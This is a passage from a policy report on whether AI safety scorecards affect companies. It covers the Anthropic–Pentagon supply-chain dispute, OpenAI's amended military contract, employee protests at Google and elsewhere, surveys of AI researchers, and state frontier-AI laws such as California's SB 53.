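On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

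Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, so a department whose suppliers develop weapons could not use the company. These restrictions are much wider than the two Anthropic had refused to drop in the negotiations.

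### OpenAI's amended agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted different wording. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted to ban both uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI allowed "all lawful purposes".

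The contract wording that OpenAI published bars the military from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit depends on rules outside the contract, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. If the Pentagon decided that a certain weapon no longer needed human control, this clause alone would not stop the military from using OpenAI's system to direct it.

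Critics quickly said the deal still seemed to leave room for mass surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 3 March OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to change it "following widespread backlash", but had not yet signed the new wording. The added text, given in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals" and expressly covers personal data that the government buys from commercial sources.

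This was a real concession, since purchased data was one of the gaps in the law that Amodei had complained about. But the clause bars only "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover another of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the service without a further change to the contract. Outsiders could not confirm this. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had not released the full contract, and that Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work, denied any obligation to share the wording.

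Public criticism very probably caused the amendment. The two sides reopened the original terms within four days of settling them, so a change was probably not already under way. Altman approached Michael about the amendment. A scorecard is an unlikely cause, because none had graded the deal. The latest AI Safety Index dated from December 2025 and had no indicator on military use, and PAX's ranking was more than six years old.

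Critics of OpenAI had two advantages that a scorecard usually lacks. They could name one contract and one missing protection, so OpenAI knew what would answer the complaint. They could also point to Anthropic, a direct rival that had just given up Pentagon business over the same issue, which made it hard for OpenAI to argue that asking for more was unreasonable. Some of OpenAI's own staff supported Anthropic, which added to the pressure.

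The amendment changed OpenAI's written terms, and OpenAI kept its revenue. Changing a contract is a bigger step than publishing a policy, because the other party can hold the company to it. Here, though, that party is the Pentagon, which has little reason to complain if OpenAI lets it do more than the contract allows.

In July OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a ban. The wording OpenAI published in February was conditional, so either the contract has since become stricter or the summary is simpler than the contract. A pledge tracker would need to find out which before giving OpenAI a point for the July statement.

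### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. It said it would put their tools to "lawful operational use". In 2019 PAX had placed Google in its best class and Amazon and Microsoft in its worst, but the Pentagon appears to have reached agreements with all three on the same terms.

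Only the companies and the Pentagon know whether any of the eight obtained firmer limits. *The Decoder* presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the Pentagon that it had released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards against misuse.

Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon found other suppliers rather than accept them, as it had when Google left Project Maven.

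The government still cared about capability. While defending the designation in court, it talked with Anthropic about using Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding security flaws. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. An agency that badly needs a product may overlook a supplier's terms or a poor scorecard grade.

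On 8 September, *The Intercept* published contract records that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the earlier awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses included logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decisions.

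All four contracts also require the company and the Pentagon to exchange information. The companies were therefore doing more than selling a finished product, which makes it harder for them to say they don't know how the military uses their models. Anthropic agreed to these terms too. It later refused two uses, but it had been willing to help with much of the rest.

Another of the documents records a Pentagon request to OpenAI for a special model with "minimal refusal rates", The Intercept (2026) reported the same day. The request does not show what OpenAI delivered, but it points to a weakness in scorecards of written policies. A company could keep its published limits on military use while training a model that seldom refuses military users, and those scorecards would miss it.

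A scorecard publisher is unlikely to get records like these by sending out a questionnaire. They came out only through a lawsuit, 14 months after the awards, and the government still blacked out much of the text.

### Official lists with legal force

Governments also publish lists that name companies for their military ties. Other people have to obey these lists, though they can look like a campaigner's blacklist. The main American ones work in quite different ways.

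| List or label | Publisher | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk designation | The Pentagon, in Anthropic's case | Use of the company's products in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it |
| Entity List | US Commerce Department | Supplying the company with American goods, software and technology without a licence |
| Chinese military companies list | The Pentagon | Pentagon contracts with the company since June 2026, and indirect purchases of its products from June 2027 |
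| A campaigner's grade | A private group | Nothing |

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, accusing it of using AI research to help modernise China's military. Z.ai denies the accusation. The listing limits what suppliers can sell to Z.ai, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the company's models, most of which are free to download, so campaigners would still have to persuade customers to avoid them.

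It is hard to measure how much the listing hurt Z.ai, because the United States had already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China. Z.ai continued to compete. It sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year after the listing, and its grade for Current Harms in the AI Safety Index rose in July 2026.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies affects buyers more directly, because the Pentagon can no longer sign contracts with companies on it. For private American businesses, the list works much like a bad grade from an influential publisher. They may still deal with listed companies, but some will avoid them for fear of stricter rules later.

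A company on an official list can ask a court to review the decision, because the government has to meet a legal standard. But when Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, challenged its place on the Pentagon's list, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in 2026 and still left the listing in place, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes. A company that dislikes its AI Safety Index grade has no such standard to appeal to, but it can legally ignore the grade.

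Official lists and campaigners' scorecards are also based on different ideas of bad conduct. Peace groups such as PAX object to certain kinds of military work for any country's army. The US government restricts trade with Z.ai for allegedly helping China's armed forces, pays OpenAI to help its own, and penalised Anthropic for refusing to help in two specific ways. An AI developer that followed PAX's advice and banned lethal autonomous weapons in its defence contracts would be doing part of what led the Pentagon to cut off Anthropic.

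## Do scorecards influence where AI researchers work?

Some AI researchers see safety grades while choosing an employer because 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want their careers to do good, points them to such grades. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) recommends comparing developers on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman ran until September 2025. When 80,000 Hours updated the guide in August 2024, AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind.

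The guide is evidence that grades reach job seekers, but not that anyone took or refused a job because of one. Most of what is known about how AI workers respond to their employers' conduct concerns particular contracts and events rather than scorecards.

### How career advisers use safety records

80,000 Hours treats the scorecard as a modest factor in deciding where to work. It also tells readers to look for costly signs of a company's intentions, such as big expenditures and corporate deals, and to be wary of what current employees say, because people tend to believe in the company they work for.

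The guide treats the type of job as at least as important as the company. It argues that protecting a powerful model from thieves is probably useful even at an irresponsible developer, but that working in that developer's communications department is not. If job seekers follow this advice, a bad grade should deter publicists more than security engineers. Security and safety specialists can be very hard to hire, so the grade would do least to keep away some of the people a company most needs.

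AI Lab Watch's grades are now more than a year old. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has newer ones. Job seekers may learn most from its governance domain, which covers how companies treat staff who speak up. In July 2026, Anthropic got a B in that domain, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+.

Job boards can go beyond giving advice and refuse to advertise a company's vacancies. In July 2024, Raemon accused OpenAI of manipulativeness, recklessness and neglect of serious safety work in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. The manager of the 80,000 Hours board replied that it had already cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety roles, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. News stories about OpenAI's conduct had prompted the cut, and the manager did not mention a scorecard grade. The manager also said the board might stop listing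 a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year, a test similar to an indicator on a small private scorecard.

People took up the argument again in February 2026, when OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement. In a forum discussion titled *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, one person called again for 80,000 Hours to drop every OpenAI role. Another replied that OpenAI might build the most powerful AI ever made, so it mattered that good people worked on its safety team. That August, the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* was advertising an OpenAI safety job. The board takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another adviser.

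In 2024, more than a thousand students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon until the companies gave up Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with the Israeli government. The pledge named the companies and the contract, so students could sign it without consulting a scorecard.

### What AI workers say they would refuse

A grade for military work can affect recruitment only if researchers object to such work, and many object to some kinds but not others. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for intelligence agencies' surveillance tools and 6 percent for military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten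 to resign if their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons.

The survey began in September 2019, about a month after PAX published its ranking of technology companies. The researchers surveyed trusted Microsoft relatively highly to develop AI in the public interest and trusted Facebook least of the American companies. PAX ranked the two in the opposite order, with Microsoft in its bottom class and Facebook in the middle. The survey question was about AI in general, not weapons, so the respondents weren't necessarily disagreeing with PAX, but they evidently based their opinions of the companies on something other than its ranking.

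People working in the American AI industry seem less hostile to defence work. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. According to a later CSET summary, only 7 percent were extremely negative.

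Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned each respondent one of five imaginary defence contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent of those who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. These figures represent only about 18 people out of 21 and 8 out of 19, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. It suggests that many researchers would want more detail than a single grade for "military ties" could provide.

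Few respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. People who disliked a project more often said they would avoid it or raise concerns with a superior. The share who would resign or threaten to seems much lower than the 31 percent in Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey, but none of these contracts was for autonomous weapons, the application that the earlier respondents disliked most. Many of those earlier respondents were also academics, who could promise to resign over a weapons project that their university was unlikely to start. Respondents in both surveys risked nothing by saying they would resign.

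The CSET results point to two obstacles for scorecards. More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, so a bad grade from an outsider has to overcome that trust. Also, only 17 percent always knew who funded the projects they worked on. A scorecard could help with the second problem by listing a company's military customers, whatever grade it gives.

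Published principles may also make recruitment easier. Aiken and colleagues asked whether the Defense Department's adoption of ethical principles for AI had changed respondents' willingness to work with it. Over half said it had not, but nearly all the others said they were now more willing. Two-thirds of respondents had not known about the principles before the survey, so some were responding to a document they had just learned about. A new policy might likewise help an AI developer recruit before anyone had checked whether the developer followed it.

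RAND, an American research organisation, found a similar pattern in a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's comparison of the two surveys. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

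CSET's survey had a response rate of 4 percent and RAND's about 1 percent, so people with strong views may be over- or under-represented. All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, either of which could have changed opinions.

### Project Maven

The best evidence that AI workers can change a company's military business comes from Google in 2018. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to develop software to detect and classify objects in drone video, and had given Google an 18-month contract. Employees objected that the work could help the military choose targets.

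In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed an open letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which said that "Google should not be in the business of war." Management at first defended the contract at issue, Project Maven, which was with the Pentagon. Several employees resigned in protest, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The same month, it published its AI Principles, which limited its work on weapons. In a 2019 survey of AI researchers by Zhang and colleagues, 59 percent supported Google's decision and 9 percent opposed it.

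Staff pressure led Google to give up revenue, and no scorecard is known to have made an AI developer do the same. The top grade Google received from PAX the following year was also a result of that staff pressure.

The protesters had some advantages. They objected to one named contract that was about to expire, so Google could satisfy them by letting it lapse, without breaking an agreement with the Pentagon. They also had colleagues across the company who could read and sign the letter.

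Some Microsoft employees called on the company that year to withdraw its bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company should support the people who defend the United States, and that taking part would give it a voice in how the military used new technology. Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract.

### Later protests at Google

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at company offices to protest Project Nimbus. Google fired dozens of them and kept the contract. Anyone considering another protest now had to weigh the risk of being fired.

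The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon set off another round of employee activism. In February 2026, two coalitions of workers, including employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands as Anthropic had, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). The following month, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

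Google was by then negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. Over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), warned that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes." The signatories also objected that Google could not see how the military used its models, because classified networks are cut off from the internet, and would have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

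Google signed anyway, and four days after the letter the Pentagon named it as one of eight suppliers for those networks. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its terms "shameful". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind researcher who said that the letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, and that many staff still didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

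Nolan's account of the protest mentions no scorecard, and the ones that existed would have been of little use to the organisers. The AI Safety Index did not cover military work until July. PAX had placed Google in its top class in 2019 and had never withdrawn that ranking, so management could have cited it more easily than the protesters.

### Why Google gave way only once

| Year | Company | What staff opposed | What management did |
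|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Project Maven | Let the contract expire |
| 2018 | Microsoft | The JEDI bid | Kept the bid and won |
| 2024 | Google | Project Nimbus | Kept the contract and dismissed protesters |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Its Pentagon agreement | Kept the agreement but changed some wording |
| 2026 | Google | Classified military work | Signed the agreement |

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks workers have lost influence because of layoffs, cost-cutting and companies' hope that AI can replace engineers. The weaker job market probably discourages ordinary staff from protesting. It explains less about the researchers who build the leading models, because AI companies still compete hard to hire them. A strong job market did not guarantee that protests would succeed either, since Microsoft overruled its staff in 2018, before the layoffs.

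She also says that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees would then have had fewer ways to hear about the 2026 letter, which would help explain why it drew about a thousand signatures when the Maven letter had drawn more than 3,000.

Larger contracts are a weaker explanation than they seem. Maven was a pilot project, and by 2026 Google had much bigger Pentagon awards for AI and cloud computing, but even the AI award was tiny beside Alphabet's revenue. Google had more reason to fear what the government might do if it refused. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had moved to cut Anthropic off from both Pentagon business and military contractors, a risk Google had not faced when it left Maven.

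OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, so Google could tell its staff that it was following the industry and that refusing would change little about what the military could do. But the protesters won in 2018 even though the Pentagon had other suppliers then too, and Palantir took on much of the Maven work after Google left.

Google's leaders had also changed their view of national security. In 2018 the company had no settled policy on weapons work, so its staff were helping to write one. By 2026 management had deleted the resulting ban and publicly argued that democracies should lead in AI, so staff were asking it to reverse a decision it had already defended.

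This change of view and the threat of government punishment probably explain the most, because they account for both management's resolve and the staff's weakness. They are hard to separate from the other causes because the layoffs, the larger contracts and the new policy all came within a few years of each other. OpenAI's case suggests that the size of the request matters too. Its staff and customers got better contract wording within days, while Google's staff could not get their company to turn down a deal.

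As a rough illustration of a more serious threat, suppose a contract brings in $50 million in profit and replacing each specialist who resigns costs the company $1 million. Fifty resignations would cancel out the profit. That is one for every 20 of the roughly 1,000 people who eventually signed the April letter. A company that also expects to be punished for refusing the contract would tolerate many more resignations.

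### What resignations do to a company

OpenAI's staff showed in autumn 2023 that a credible threat to leave can be powerful. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of dishonesty, employees threatened to leave, possibly for Microsoft, and Altman regained control and replaced the board. But the employees were defending their chief executive, and many of them could have kept working together at the new company, while someone who quits over a weapons contract usually leaves alone.

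Leaving can also be expensive. 80,000 Hours warns that AI companies often pay people more the longer they stay, at least for the first few years, and that some employees stay after they think they should leave. A bad grade may therefore influence a candidate with several offers more than someone who already works at the company.

Several senior safety researchers left OpenAI in spring 2024. They complained of a lack of support, and the company had reportedly not given their team the 20 percent of its computing power that it had publicly promised. Pledge trackers look for broken pledges like this one, but the researchers had learned of it from inside the company. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left.

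Resignations like these may make a company less careful, because the people most likely to leave are the ones who would have objected to the next bad decision. A scorecard that influenced recruitment could have the same effect. If cautious researchers all chose the developer with the best grade, that developer would gain skilled staff, but its lower-rated rivals would be left with employees who cared less about the risks.

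## Have scorecards shaped law and official policy?

The clearest official use of an AI scorecard comes from California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits for the largest AI models, and said any such law had to rest on empirical evidence. He then convened a group of experts. Their report drew on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they publish, and became the basis for SB 53, the state's AI safety law.

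### How the scores reached Sacramento

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the 2024 Transparency Index "a key resource". It quotes average scores of 34 percent for disclosure about training data, 31 percent for measures that reduce risk and 15 percent for a model's effects after release. It uses these scores to argue that policy should push companies to disclose more.

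But Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, was also a lead writer of the report that cites it. The citation is therefore weaker evidence of the scorecard's reach than one from an unconnected legislator would be, though the connection doesn't make the scores wrong.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a non-profit, also cited the Transparency Index in its comments on the group's draft, giving the average scores of 37 out of 100 for 2023 and 58 for 2024. A reader could cite the low scores as evidence that a law is needed, or the rise as evidence that companies were improving without one.

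The scores seem to have mattered less once the legislature took over. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from September, says the bill seeks to implement the experts' recommendations. It quotes their paragraph on safety practices but stops just before the sentence that gives the Transparency Index's scores. The law also leaves out much of what the scorecard measures, such as the hired labour and energy that go into a model.

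### Weaker claims of influence

Wan and colleagues say policymakers incorporated the Transparency Index's first edition into the European Union's AI Act and into a bill in the US Congress. The evidence for both claims is weak. The European Parliament had already proposed transparency duties for foundation models in June 2023, four months before that edition came out, though the scorecard could have influenced the final negotiations.

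The American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, doesn't mention the scorecard, but it calls for some of the same information, including how workers labelled the training data and how much computing power the developer used. Its stated reasons are copyright lawsuits and inaccurate or biased output. Its sponsor, Don Beyer, introduced a new version in March 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. The new version drops the item on data labelling and exempts fully open-source models, so it overlaps less with the scorecard.

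The White House commitments study came too late to supply SB 53's main provisions. Wang and colleagues published it in August 2025, and the Assembly committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that the bill already covered safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. They recommend that pledges be precise, suited to each kind of company and open to public checking. They note that some of this advice was already followed in a 2024 set of White House pledges on image-based sexual abuse, which predate the study.

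Companies' pledges influenced law and policy more directly than the scores measuring them did. A California State Senate press release says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning developers' promises to test their models and adopt safety protocols.

Any influence the AI Safety Index had on SB 53 is harder to establish. Sneha Revanur, one of the Index's reviewers, leads Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. But Encode campaigns for AI laws anyway, so its support for SB 53 can't be credited to the Index.

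The Index might also affect legislation by grading how companies lobby. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers singled out OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month. OpenAI still got a B- for Information Sharing, the domain that includes lobbying. With equal weights, the lobbying indicator would make up only 1.7 percent of the overall score, probably too little to change a company's position on a law it expects to be expensive.

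In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. They did not need a scorecard grade to make this argument, because anyone could check it by comparing the pledge with the dates of Google's documents. A pledge tracker might still have drawn attention to the problem.

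### What the new laws require

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a possible blueprint for other transparency measures. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the experts' report. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

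These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a significant change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them.

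Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks, but this protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The final negotiations removed protection for contractors.

SB 53 doesn't require audits. The July version would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own protocols. Legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

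New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

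The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and share it with the EU's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and normally have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They also promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026.

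### Points for obeying the law

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index prints provisions of these three state laws and the Code beside its own indicators. The institute says it included them only as context for reviewers and did not use the laws to set grading thresholds. Still, a large developer can now do some of what the Index rewards just by complying with California law.

| What the AI Safety Index looks for | What SB 53 requires of large developers | What the company still decides |
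|---|---|---|
| A good safety framework | A published framework that covers set topics | How strict its thresholds and safeguards are |
| Reports of serious incidents | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether to report incidents outside the law's definition |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An anonymous channel and no retaliation, for certain safety staff | Whether to publish the policy and cover everyone else |
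| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Which tests to run |
| Testing by outsiders | A statement of how far outsiders took part | Whether to involve any |
| Limits on military use | Nothing | All of it |

California now has requirements on frameworks, whistleblowing and incident reports. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the indicators on these three subjects would make up about 31 percent of a company's overall score.

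Minimal compliance with SB 53 would not earn all of those points. The law requires companies to describe their approach but sets no standard for how good it must be, while the reviewers judge its quality. In 2026 xAI had a published framework and got a D for Safety Frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had none and got a D-, a difference worth about 0.05 points overall.

The institute says that Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings largely reflect China's regulations "rather than independent safety leadership". Law may also partly explain American companies' grades. Meta published its fuller framework three months after California's SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind and xAI had not explained the changes they made to their frameworks in 2025, when California did not require companies to justify significant changes. California did require this by February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise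 to pause and explained why.

Most of the frameworks date from around the Seoul deadline in February 2025, before California legislators passed SB 53, so the law can't fully explain them. Average scores in the AI Safety Index fell in the first edition after the law took effect, so neither the law nor the Index produced a general improvement that year.

The same problem will affect other scorecards. Companies did worst on protecting model weights in the White House study, and SB 53 now requires large developers to describe those protections in their frameworks. If the score rises in a future study, the law will be the first explanation to consider. Wan and colleagues find that companies that signed the EU Code score slightly higher on transparency than those that did not. Most of the difference comes from information about how people use models, such as usage policies, and the companies that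 signed may have been more open to begin with.

Better evidence of a scorecard's influence would come from practices it rewards but no law requires, or from companies too small for the law to cover. For example, the Index rewards human uplift trials, which SB 53 doesn't require, but no company ran any for the models covered in 2026.

### Military use falls outside these laws

SB 53 barely addresses military AI. It defines a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The law also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", an exemption legislators added late in the process.

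The reported use of Claude in the Minab school strike would probably fall outside this definition, because a human apparently made the final decision and the exemption covers any lawful American military operation. Developers may also black out parts of their published frameworks to protect national security.

The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main duties under the New York and Illinois laws concern frameworks, incidents and audits, and none of these limits what a developer can sell to an army. This makes the Index's military indicator unusually useful for measuring the Index's influence. If a developer published its military contract terms next year, these laws would not be the reason, though a staff protest or bad publicity might be.

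It is unclear whether company rankings have influenced the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The talks concern what states may develop and use, whereas PAX's 2019 ranking covered which suppliers had set limits on their work. Diplomats could learn from the ranking that private companies were working on relevant technology, but not where to draw a legal line. They could also have heard PAX's arguments through its treaty campaign without reading the ranking. Seven years after the ranking, governments still had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

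At least in the United States, national policy has moved further from what PAX wanted. The Pentagon now insists on "any lawful use" terms.

### Do scorecards hasten law or delay it?

One view is that scorecards make it easier to pass laws. They turn a vague complaint about secrecy into a list of missing facts that a legislature can require companies to publish. Pledges help too, because leading developers that have published safety frameworks can't easily argue that writing one is impossible. They may also want a law that makes their rivals do the same. Anthropic, which already had a framework, supported SB 53.

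California offers evidence that scorecards have influenced law. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the Transparency Index was one of the few sources that measured how much companies were withholding. But the veto, the existing pledges and the campaign for the bill probably mattered more, and all three would have existed without the scorecard.

The opposite view is that pledges and scorecards let governments put off legislation. The companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Wang and colleagues warn that such promises can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing. A government could add to that false impression by using a scorecard in place of inspectors. However, Wang and colleagues' own scoring exposed how much of what companies had promised lacked public evidence. In California,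 low scores also served as an argument for acting.

A more plausible concern is that scorecards steer governments towards weak laws. Outsiders can measure disclosure more easily than safety, so their best data is on disclosure, and a law that requires it is easy for companies to accept. SB 53 fits this pattern, although lobbying more directly explains why it lost its audit requirement. SB 53 also did not stop Illinois from going further and passing its own audit requirement within a year.

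Congress could still reverse that. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that companies want one federal transparency rule instead of several state ones, and that the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state laws. Beyer's 2026 bill has no clause overriding state laws. But if Congress combined a disclosure rule like Beyer's with the White House's plan, developers might have to publish more about their models but avoid the Illinois audits.
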